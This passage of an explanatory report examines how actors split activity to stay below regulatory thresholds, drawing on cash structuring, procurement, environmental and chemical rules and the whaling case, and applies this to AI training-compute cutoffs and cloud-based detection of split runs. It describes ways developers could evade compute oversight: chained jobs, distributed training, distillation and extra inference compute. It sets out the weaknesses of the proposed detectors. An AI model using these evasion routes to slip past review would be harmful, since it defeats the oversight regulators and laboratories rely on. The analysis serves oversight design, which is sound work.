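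The IRS had changed its policy before the audit appeared. In October 2014, the month the *New York Times* reported on the seizures, it stopped pursuing money from legal sources except in exceptional circumstances. Structuring investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. Still, the agency did not accept that it had misused the law. Its head of criminal investigation, Richard Weber, replied that the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. He was right about the statute, but the auditors objected that the IRS had punished breaches of the reporting rule for their own sake, when the rule existed to help find other crimes.

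In July 2019 Congress turned most of the new policy into law. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime or regulatory violation. The IRS must make a good-faith effort to find and notify the owners within 30 days. An owner who asks for a hearing normally gets the money back unless a court finds, within another 30 days, probable cause for both the structuring and the underlying illegality. These limits apply only to IRS seizures, and structuring lawful money is still a crime.

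A laboratory that suspended every team with several runs just below its cutoff would repeat the IRS's mistake, probably with more false alarms, because small experiments are normal in research. An inquiry disrupts a team's work much less than a suspension, so reviewers could first ask for the runs' checkpoints and plans, and suspend work only if these showed that the team had bypassed a required review.

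### Companies divided below a tax line

The seizure cases show what happens when officials act on a suspicious pattern. Economists have tried to use tax and procurement data to measure how often people split things to escape a rule, which those cases don't show.

Kazuki Onji (2009), in *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, studied Japan's value-added tax, introduced in 1989 at 3 percent. A firm normally paid tax on its sales and deducted the tax on its purchases. Firms with sales of up to 500 million yen could choose a simpler method, which assumed that purchases made up 80 percent of sales, or 90 percent for wholesalers. A firm whose purchases were a smaller share of sales than the method assumed paid less tax by choosing it.

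Suppose a retailer had sales of 900 million yen and purchases of 540 million. Under the normal method, it would owe 3 percent of the difference, or 10.8 million yen. If the owner split it into two companies with sales of 450 million each, both could use the simple method. Each would owe 3 percent of 90 million yen, for a total of 5.4 million. That is half the original tax, though the shops would still sell the same things.

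Onji compared the distribution of company sizes before and after the tax began and found that companies clustered just below the 500 million yen line afterward. He interpreted this as evidence that large firms had posed as several small ones by incorporating parts of the business separately. The before-and-after comparison makes it unlikely that the cluster arose only because 500 million is a round number, but it does not show how firms got below the line. As in Spain, some may have limited or underreported their sales instead of moving a department into a new subsidiary. To confirm that a firm had split, a researcher would need to track ownership and check whether a new company appeared as the old one shrank.

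An owner who divides a company can choose the size of each part and may put one just below the threshold. A bunching estimate can detect that part, but not the two equal halves of the split training run in the earlier example.

### Czech public contracts

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, examined a reform of public purchasing in the Czech Republic. From 2006, officials could use a simpler procedure for contracts below certain thresholds, which let them choose which firms to invite to bid. Above those thresholds, they had to let any qualified firm compete. The threshold for construction work was initially 20 million koruna. Officials estimated a contract's value themselves before the bidding, and that estimate determined which procedure applied, so an official who wanted to avoid open competition could set the estimate below the threshold.

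As in Japan, the thresholds were new, so Palguta and Pertold could compare contracts from before and after the reform. They found that contracts bunched just below the thresholds after officials gained this discretion. Contracts in the manipulated range were about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which Czech law then permitted through shares that belonged to whoever held the certificates.

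An official could have kept a contract under the threshold by dividing a project, leaving out some of the work or writing down a low estimate, and the bunching does not show which method officials used. The finding on anonymous owners is more informative because it suggests why some officials wanted the discretion. Officials who only wanted less paperwork would have no obvious reason to favor firms that hid their owners. However, anonymous ownership does not prove corruption, and the study could not show that any particular contract was corrupt.

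An AI laboratory could borrow this approach. If runs just below its cutoff were much more likely than slightly smaller ones to end up in products, the laboratory would have reason to examine them, though this would not prove that any team had avoided review.

### What counts as one purchase

Procurement law has to define what counts as a single purchase because public bodies buy the same things repeatedly. Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials may not break a requirement into smaller purchases "merely to" use simpler procedures or avoid the rules for larger purchases. The word "merely" means that the official's reason matters. For example, a base may order paint for two buildings in different months because it will repaint them at different times.

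The EU's 2014 procurement directive relies less on motive. A buyer may not choose a method of estimating a contract's value with the intention of escaping the directive, but the rule on division depends on effect. A buyer may not divide a purchase if doing so takes it outside the directive, unless "objective reasons" justify the division. An official who divides a contract out of ignorance can therefore breach the directive.

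For recurring purchases, the directive also requires buyers to use either the total value of similar contracts over the previous 12 months, adjusted for expected changes, or the estimated total over the 12 months after the first delivery. Suppose the directive applies above roughly €220,000, and a city places three €100,000 orders for office furniture in one year. Each order is below the threshold, but if they are part of a regular need, the city must treat them as a €300,000 purchase. The directive normally counts all departments of a public body together, and a department counts separately only if it is independently responsible for its own purchasing.

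Other American cash rules define related transactions more loosely. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) requires car dealers and other businesses to report cash above $10,000 from one transaction or from "2 or more related transactions". Payments within 24 hours count as related, as do later ones if the business knows or has reason to know that they belong to a connected series. For cash carried across the border, the U.S. Code lets the Treasury treat "closely related events" as happening at one time. Such flexible wording is harder to evade than a fixed period but leaves people less certain about when they must report.

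### Projects that harm the same place

In environmental law, small projects can escape review even when nobody has split up a larger one. EU law requires an environmental assessment before certain projects likely to have significant effects. Ireland had exempted several kinds of project below a fixed size, including peat extraction on less than 50 hectares, and the European Commission took Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice over the exemptions.

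In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96, the Court ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by using size alone to decide which projects needed assessment, because a small project in a sensitive place can do serious damage. Ireland had also failed to stop developers from escaping assessment by splitting a project. The Court said that projects must not all avoid assessment if together they are likely to have significant effects.

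The Irish evidence shows why the Court considered combined effects as well as deliberate division. Peat extraction had become mechanized and much more intensive, and valuable bogs were disappearing, yet no peat project had ever undergone an assessment. Separate developers could also plant new forests next to one another while each stayed below 70 hectares over three years. Together they could change the landscape as much as one large project would, even if they had no common plan and did not know about each other.

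This approach fits the purpose of the rule, but the outcome then depends on a judgment about effects. A developer planting 60 hectares may not know what its neighbors plan. If the authority adds their projects together, the last applicant can face an assessment that the earlier ones avoided. Unlike a bank that adds up one customer's deposits, the authority also has to decide how close two projects must be and which effects to combine.

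### Tanks that can leak together

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to analyze and control the hazards of any process that involves more than a specified quantity of a dangerous chemical. For chlorine, the threshold is 1,500 pounds. A plant might try to avoid the rule by storing 1,800 pounds in three tanks of 600 pounds each, but physically connected tanks count as one process.

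The regulation, 29 CFR 1910.119, treats interconnected vessels as a single process. It does the same for separate vessels if they are close enough for the chemical to be involved in a potential release. If pipes connect the three chlorine tanks, the plant has one process with 1,800 pounds and must comply. The same may be true without pipes if an explosion at one tank could rupture the others. If the plant moves the tanks far enough apart, they count separately. This is consistent with the rule's purpose, because no single accident can then release all the chlorine.

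The limit applies to the amount a process contains at one time. A plant that receives 1,000 pounds of chlorine every week and uses it up before the next delivery stays below the limit, however much it uses in a year. Spreading the supply over time reduces the largest possible leak, whereas spreading a training run over time does not make the finished model less capable.

### Links, periods and intent

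These rules define the whole in quite different ways:

| Rule | What it adds together | Period | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash report | Known cash in or cash out for one person at one bank | One business day | No |
| US structuring offense | Transactions at any number of institutions | No fixed period | Yes, the purpose must be to evade a report |
| US federal purchasing | Parts of one requirement | No fixed period | Yes |
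| EU public purchasing | Parts of one purchase, and similar recurring contracts | 12 months for recurring contracts | Not for division, but objective reasons can justify it |
| EU environmental assessment | Projects with significant combined effects | No fixed period | No |
| US chemical safety | Connected vessels, or vessels close enough to share a release | Contents at one time | No |

The period over which a laboratory adds up runs determines how long a team must wait between them to avoid review. Suppose the invented laboratory added up each team's runs over seven days, and a review took ten days. A team that split its run in two could wait a week between the halves and still save three days. With a 14-day period, waiting would take longer than the review. A project ten times the cutoff would need ten parts and nine waits, so even the seven-day period would delay it by nine weeks.

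A longer period closes that gap but also counts more unrelated work together. If the laboratory added up each team's runs over a year, the earlier ablation study of twelve small runs would need review, although no model in it came near the cutoff. The chemical rule avoids this problem because it combines parts based on whether they can cause harm together, rather than who owns them. For training runs, the closest equivalent to a pipe between tanks is a checkpoint that carries one run's results into the next.

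A good link also reduces the need to prove intent. A bank can add up a customer's deposits for the day without knowing what the customer intended, whereas prosecutors in structuring cases had to prove the customer's state of mind, and a dispute over that requirement reached the Supreme Court. But a rule that ignores intent covers only the links it defines. Ratzlaf visited different banks on the same day, which the aggregation rule did not cover, so his conduct could be prosecuted only under an offense based on purpose.

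The EU's test for divided purchases lies between these approaches. The buyer must justify the division, so officials don't have to prove a bad motive, but a good explanation is still a defense. Under the same test, a team whose run stopped at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and resumed a week later could point to a hardware failure in the cluster's records. If it had no such record and its original plan called for one run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the laboratory could require the review without accusing anyone of lying.

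## How split training runs can be counted together and detected

A laboratory that records which checkpoint each training job started from can add up all the computation used to train a finished model, even if the training was split across many jobs. A cloud provider usually cannot see its customers' checkpoints, so it has to infer which jobs belong together from dates, customer identities and network traffic.

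### Jobs, lineages and projects

The hypothetical laboratory could compare three compute totals with its cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP. A job count treats each continuous run separately. A lineage count adds up the compute from all the runs that contributed to one model's parameters. A project count adds up the compute from everything a team ran for one purpose, including models it later discarded.

If A(m) is the set of runs in the lineage of model m, and c(r) is the computation used in run r, then

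lineage total of m = sum of c(r) over every run r in A(m),

with each run counted once.

Suppose a team trains a model in three jobs of 4 × 10²³ FLOP each, with each new job starting from the previous job's last checkpoint. No single job reaches the cutoff, but the lineage total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the finished model needs review.

Now suppose the team trains a base model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, makes ten copies and trains each copy for a further 5 × 10²² FLOP, perhaps to specialize in a different language. Each finished model has a lineage total of 8.5 × 10²³, which is under the cutoff. The project total is 8 × 10²³ + 10 × 5 × 10²² = 1.3 × 10²⁴, which is over it. (Adding the ten lineage totals would give 8.5 × 10²⁴, but only by counting the base run ten times.)

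| Case | Largest job | Largest lineage | Project | Counts that exceed 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three jobs in a chain | 4 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Lineage, project |
| One base, ten separate branches | 8 × 10²³ | 8.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Project |
| Same ten branches, merged into one model | 8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Lineage, project |
| Twelve ablation runs from scratch | 10²³ | 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Project |

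In the third case, engineers merge the models, for example by averaging their parameters. The merged model draws on the base run and all ten branches. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding the computation unique to each branch, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴.

If the review is meant to examine what a single model can do, the lineage count fits best. It catches the chain and the merged model without flagging the ablation study. It also needs no time limit, so a team gains nothing by waiting between jobs. A project count would be more useful to a laboratory that wanted early notice of large research efforts, whatever models they produce.

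### What the EU and California count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come close to a lineage count. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run. Anything the provider, or others acting on its behalf, then does to the model counts as part of the same model, both before and after release. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

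A provider must estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use. For example, a company that pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold.

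California's SB 53 has a much shorter rule. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Both rules would therefore add up the three jobs in a chain, but the Commission goes into far more detail about other computation:

| Computation | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
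|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not specified |
| Training models that engineers later merge | Counts | Not specified |
| Testing a finished model | Does not count | Not specified |
| Research that helps only through what staff learn | Does not count | Not specified |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Not specified |

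A model's compute total can change greatly depending on whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and engineers keep the best tenth to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP for the trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The EU guidelines count data generation toward the small model's total unless the data is public, and here it would make up 97 percent of that total.

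Erben and colleagues would have left most synthetic data out of the count, because developers can reuse it for other models, just as they can reuse text written by people, and auditors would struggle to tell which model produced it. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

They also differ from the Commission on how to count compute for models built from other models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, they suggest counting only the largest single total, 10²⁵, because the combination may add few new capabilities. They concede that this could let a developer hide computation, though they knew of no evidence that anyone would do so. The Commission counts the training of all the combined parameters, so its total would be 10²⁶ if the ten models had no training in common.

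The exclusion for research depends on how a team used the results, not on what it called the run. An exploratory run's computation doesn't count if the run only taught the staff a better method, but it does count if they used its checkpoint as the starting point for a product. If a team trains ten branches and releases only the best one, it is less clear whether the other nine count. The Commission counts discarded samples of synthetic data because engineers needed them to select the good ones, and the same reasoning could apply to the discarded branches. Erben and colleagues would exclude those branches because they did not change the released model's parameters.

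Even with a clear definition, the total is uncertain. The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The provider must document its assumptions, so investigators can check them if many estimates turn out to be slightly too low.

### When another company continues the training

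A lineage can pass from one company to another, because many developers publish their models' parameters and anyone can then train those models further. If every small change made a company responsible for the whole lineage, a company that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning could take on the duties of one that had spent $100 million.

The European Commission therefore treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification changes the model significantly. As a guide, it considers a change significant if it takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is 4 × 10²⁴, so a company that adds 5 × 10²⁴ becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is one-third of the relevant legal threshold,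 or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk.

The Commission chose a ratio because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. Training on an extra billion tokens, for example, takes ten times as much computation for a model with ten times as many parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, together with a cost above $10 million.

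The one-third rule leaves a gap that counting all the compute in a model's lineage would close. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the European threshold. But the first company's own training stays below that threshold, and the second company adds only 22 percent of the original compute, which is less than one-third. The guidelines also set no rule for adding up several modifications by the same company. The Commission can respond by designating a model as having systemic risk, and it describes the one-third line as indicative.

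SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. That wording appears to exclude a company that adds a small amount of training to someone else's model, even if the model's combined training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

### Triggers based on growth and time

Once a lineage has passed a fixed cutoff, every later version is above it too. A laboratory that reviewed each version in full would spend much of its time on minor updates, but if it reviewed only the first one above the cutoff, it could miss a large improvement made in small steps. It needs another rule for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new review.

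OpenAI and Anthropic both once used growth in effective compute for this purpose. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in method. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP that uses it counts as 2 × 10²⁴. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least once per doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase.

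Anthropic also required tests every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without much extra computation. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months' worth of such improvements. It set its test thresholds slightly below the capabilities that worried it, so that a model would be less likely to become dangerous between tests.

A growth trigger catches gradual increases only if each new version of a model is compared with the last version that reviewers tested. Suppose a doubling of effective compute triggers a test, and each version has 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. The third new version has 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the effective compute of the last tested version, so it triggers a test. If the laboratory compared each version only with its immediate predecessor, no version would trigger one.

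Effective compute is also hard to measure, because a new method may save far more compute at large scale than at small scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a team that had tested the new method only on small models could honestly report that effective compute grew 10 percent, when the true figure for its large model was 300 percent.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the doubling rule with one that covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and a safety roadmap. Dividing the work doesn't help a team avoid a rule based on expected capability, because the finished model's expected capability is the same either way. But someone has to judge before testing whether a model could plausibly reach a threshold, and a team in a hurry may be too quick to decide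 that it couldn't.

### Detecting linked jobs from cloud records

A government that wants to check developers' figures needs a source other than the developer. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes using the records of companies that rent out computing power. Seferis and Fist borrow the word "structuring" from the law on cash transactions and apply it to developers who divide or disguise their training to avoid regulation.

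Their proposal assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers would be able to host frontier training. It also assumes that each provider would verify its customers' identities and record how many chips every job used, how long it ran, and how much data moved between machines and in and out of the data center. Providers would share information about large jobs with one another or report it to a central regulator, using code numbers instead of customers' names. Much of this already exists, but the information sharing is only partly in place and would require governments in several jurisdictions to cooperate.

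Providers would not read customers' code or data. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that chips able to confirm such details without revealing them would take two to four years to introduce. Until then, the system would have to rely on measurements taken from outside the job.

The system first sorts jobs into three classes. Jobs that the customer declares as training go into the training class. For any other job, the system compares three measurements with fixed limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. It classifies the job as training if all three reach their limits, as potential training if only one or two do, and as non-training if none does. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ on total operations at this stage, so that the system keeps track of jobs much smaller than the threshold.

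Next, the system adds up each customer's jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. It then checks mixtures of the two. If a combined total or a combined rate is too high, the system flags the customer for inspection.

Suppose a customer runs 15 successive jobs of 8 × 10²⁴ operations each. Every job is below the legal threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the system flags the customer. It would also flag the customer if the jobs were split between two providers, as long as both reported them under the same code number.

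The limit on the rate addresses very slow training. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a new model within about 18 months, and they are less concerned about a model that takes three years or more because the rest of the field will have advanced by then. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires an average of about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ per second, the full rated speed of roughly 1,100 Nvidia H100s, no matter how many jobs the customer divides the work into.

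### How strong the case for detection is

Seferis and Fist call detection "likely feasible" in their paper's title. They support this by listing ways a developer might divide or disguise training and explaining why their system should detect each one. But they did not test the system on records of real jobs, so nobody knows how many split runs it would catch or how often it would flag innocent customers. Public cloud records exist, but Seferis and Fist note that these do not represent frontier training.

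Their argument about successive jobs is the most convincing because it is largely arithmetic. If the provider measures each job correctly and knows who the customer is, the total is the same however the customer divides the work. They also argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training requires. This supports their decision to classify a job as potential training when any one measurement is high.

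That decision would lead to false alarms. The rule for successive jobs does not require evidence that one job continued another, so a customer that trained 15 unrelated models of 8 × 10²⁴ operations each would look the same as one that trained a single model in 15 parts. A large weather simulation could also be counted as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect few customers at this scale and consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed training run. An inspection is milder than the seizures in the American structuring cases, but it may still expose trade secrets and delay work. Seferis and Fist do not estimate how many unnecessary inspections there would be.

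A provider may be able to detect simultaneous jobs that train one model, because the machines normally have to exchange large amounts of data, which the provider can measure. Researchers have greatly reduced this traffic, but the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used models of at most about a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist concede that their system would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model almost independently, and they recommend that governments follow the research closely. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) takes the possibility of such evasion more seriously, and its abstract calls for additional measures such as whistleblowing and chip tracking.

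In autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball raised a related objection in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He was responding to proposals that data centers verify the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train a large model. He argued that if each facility applied the threshold separately, a developer could split a training run across several facilities and stay below it at each. Ball did not claim that this was practical at the frontier. He thought it might never be possible across data centers owned by different companies, but he expected progress because nearly every developer would benefit from pooling its sites.

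His criticism applies more to facility-level rules than to the system that Seferis and Fist propose, which adds up a customer's jobs across sites. The American export rule on remote access to chips also counts linked data centers together. But adding up jobs across sites works only if the records identify the customer consistently. If two companies have the same owner, investigators must decide whether to count them together, as FinCEN had to decide for three businesses run by one person.

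### What a correct total can miss

Even a perfect count of training computation may not show how capable a model is. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can improve a model while adding little to its official total. The paper discusses the EU AI Act, the American executive order that President Trump later revoked, and California's vetoed SB 1047. It was written before SB 53 existed.

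The executive order did not clearly include fine-tuning, one of these techniques. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it uses 14.4 percent as much computation as the original training. They therefore proposed counting fine-tuning that used more than 15 percent as much. The EU and California now count a developer's own fine-tuning at any size.

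Model reuse is a harder problem. In distillation, for example, a new "student" model learns from an existing "teacher" model and needs less training to reach a given level of capability. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a reduction in training compute of up to a factor of ten. A model that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then count as having used up to 2 × 10²⁵, twice the European threshold. The Commission did not adopt such a multiplier, and it leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total.

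Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then continue its training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 percent of the computation needed to train the larger model from scratch. If a model made this way used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, training it from scratch would have taken between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵. The European threshold lies within that range, so a regulator that adjusted for the saving could not tell whether the model exceeded the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos say that most such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings.

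The remaining technique is to let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computation per answer can make up for a hundredfold reduction in training computation. This makes each answer more expensive, so it suits a few difficult problems better than a service with millions of users. Neither the EU guidelines nor SB 53 counts computation that customers use after release, and a lineage record would not include it.

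Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate cited by Seferis and Fist. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a system that added up every job correctly would not flag it. Regulators would have to lower the threshold, which would also cover many older models, or use capability tests alongside it.

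### Cloud records and the developer's own

A cloud provider and a developer each hold information that the other lacks:

| Question | Cloud provider's records | Developer's lineage records |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the job? | The customer, if identity checks work | The team and project |
| How much computation did it use? | Number of chips, hours and sometimes utilization | The same, plus a figure from parameters and tokens |
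| Did it continue an earlier job? | An inference from timing and data traffic | The checkpoint it started from |
| What happened at other providers? | Nothing, unless providers share records | All the developer's jobs, if staff log them |
| Why did the team run it? | The customer's declaration | Plans, messages and later use of the model |

The laboratory's own records are much more useful than the proposed cloud system for applying its internal cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP. The cloud system starts at about that size and is meant to detect totals a hundred times larger. It also could not distinguish the chain of three jobs from three unrelated models, whereas a record of the starting checkpoint would show whether the jobs were linked. To apply a lineage rule, the laboratory's software would only need to record each run's computation and starting checkpoints.

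The developer controls these records, and an engineer can forget to enter a starting checkpoint or leave it out on purpose. A cloud provider's meter is harder for the developer to alter, so reviewers can use it to check whether the records are complete.

Suppose the laboratory rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, and they run at 40 percent of their rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second. They perform

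1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the lineage log accounts for only 6 × 10²³, reviewers should ask about the rest. The staff may have used it to test models, generate text or run jobs that failed. They may also have trained something they did not log.

Such a gap is not strong evidence of concealment. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, each pairing one based on hardware with one based on the model's design, and found that they differed by an average factor of 1.4. The factor of 1.7 here is within the normal spread. The meter is also less informative when several programs share a chip, because current tools cannot separate the chip's utilization by program.

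Regulators could compare a model's test scores with its reported computation as well. A model that performed far better than others of the same reported size would deserve a closer look, though its developer might have found a better algorithm. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, because an engineer who knows that two jobs trained the same model can report the connection, while a cloud provider would have to guess.

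The two kinds of record are independent only if different companies keep them. Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, train in their own data centers, so one company controls both the meter and the log. For rented chips, Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators authority to obtain providers' data. They concluded that comprehensive verification would probably require new laws or international agreements.

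## How courts and investigators tell research from production

Reviewers can use a log of starting checkpoints to determine whether two jobs trained the same model, but the log doesn't show what the team wanted the model for. When a team at the invented laboratory uses the waiver for exploratory runs, everyone may agree on the run's size and lineage and still disagree about whether it needed review, because an honest experiment and the first version of a product could have identical records on the day the run ends.

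Courts and investigators in other fields have had to decide what a project was really for. The most detailed decision concerns Japan's whaling in the Antarctic.

### Whaling under research permits

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. But the whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and the moratorium does not apply to whaling under those permits. Japan began a research program, JARPA, the next season. Over 18 years its ships killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. A larger program, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Japan sold the meat from the whales, which the convention allows.

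Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the JARPA II program was commercial whaling disguised as research. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled for Australia by 12 votes to 4 and ordered Japan to revoke the program's permits.

The Court considered the convention's phrase in two parts. It accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research because the program's staff collected and analyzed data systematically. To decide whether Japan killed the whales *for purposes of* that research, it examined whether the program's design and operation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

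The Court did not judge whether those aims were scientifically important or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them. It declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria, based mainly on the views of an expert it called, but the Court rejected them because they described well-conceived research rather than the meaning of the term in the treaty. The Court did not accept Japan's own view of the program as final, however, and required Japan to explain the objective basis for its decisions.

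### Comparing the aims with the catch

Japan said JARPA II would monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, track changes in the structure of whale stocks and improve the management of minke whales. Japan relied mainly on the ecosystem and competition research to explain why the new program needed more whales. The annual target for minke whales rose from 400 to 850 (both plus or minus 10 percent), and Japan added targets of 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

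The number of whales a study needs depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect and how long they will wait. Japan's research plan included calculations for the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If that share started at 90 percent, the plan gave these annual samples:

| Yearly change to detect | Whales per year in a 6-year study | Whales per year in a 12-year study |
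|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| −1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| −2% | 348 | 45 |

The pattern comes from the statistics of fitting a trend. If d is the yearly change and T the number of years, then approximately

whales needed per year ∝ 1 / (d² × T³).

Doubling the length of the study therefore cuts the annual sample to about an eighth, and looking for a rate of change twice as large cuts it to about a quarter. A researcher who wanted a particular number of whales could usually find a study length and a rate of change to justify it.

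Australia argued that Japan had first chosen a total of about 850 whales and then worked backward from that number. Nobody disputed the formula, but the Court was concerned that the plan gave little reason for most of the values Japan entered into it, even though those values consistently led to a total of about 850. During the hearings, Japan also changed its explanation for the six-year period, which its own expert, Lars Walløe, called arbitrary.

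The plan for the other two species weakened Japan's case further. Japan used a 12-year period for fin and humpback whales, so useful results on them would arrive long after the program's first six-year review. Even over 12 years, the planned sample of 50 whales of each species a year was too small. Japan's own calculations showed that it needed at least 131 a year to detect a chosen change in the age at sexual maturity. Japan was therefore justifying a large minke catch by a study of competition among species, but its plans for fin and humpback whales could not support that study.

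The Court also compared the plan with what Japan did:

| | Plan | Result by the time of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whales | 850 a year | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whales | 50 a year after a two-year trial | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whales | 50 a year after a two-year trial | None |
| Duration | Six-year phases with no end date | First phase complete, targets unchanged |
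| Peer-reviewed papers | No number set | Two, using data from seven and two minke whales |

Japan attributed the small minke catches to a ship fire and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. It had spared the humpbacks at the request of the whaling commission's chair. The Court accepted that sabotage could have reduced some catches, but Japan had taken only 505 and 551 minke whales in the two seasons before the sabotage it described.

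Japan said that it could still get useful results from fewer whales by running the program for longer or accepting less precision. This made the Court doubt that the program had ever needed 850 whales a year. Japan also did not change its aims or targets as catches fell. A research team that expected 850 samples and received 450 would normally have to recalculate what it could learn.

The two papers were not about the program's stated aims, although Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales by then. The Court accepted that the main results would take years to appear, but still considered the output limited. It also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether nonlethal methods could replace some of the killing.

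### Why the Court did not have to establish motive

Australia had evidence that pointed to a motive. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary subcommittee that the program was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which he said people prized as sashimi. The Court did not base its decision on what officials wanted, but it cited this remark to answer Japan's argument that research whaling, unlike commercial whaling, may target species with little market value.

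The International Court of Justice reasoned that governments often pursue several goals at once. A whaling program can still be research if an official hopes to sell the meat, but that hope cannot justify killing more whales than the research requires. The court held that the research objectives "alone must be sufficient to justify" the program. The invented laboratory could apply the same test by setting aside any planned product and considering whether the team would still have a reason to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

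The Court also avoided deciding whether JARPA II was commercial. It interpreted the whaling bans as covering everything except research and aboriginal subsistence whaling, so the bans applied once it found that the research exemption did not. A laboratory could word its waiver the same way, so that any run that did not qualify as exploratory would need full review. Reviewers would not have to prove that the team had intended to release the model.

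The Court ruled against the program even though it found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had met its duty to submit its research plan to the commission's Scientific Committee before issuing permits. The plan contained all the required information but did not justify the number of whales to be killed.

### What the dissenting judges objected to

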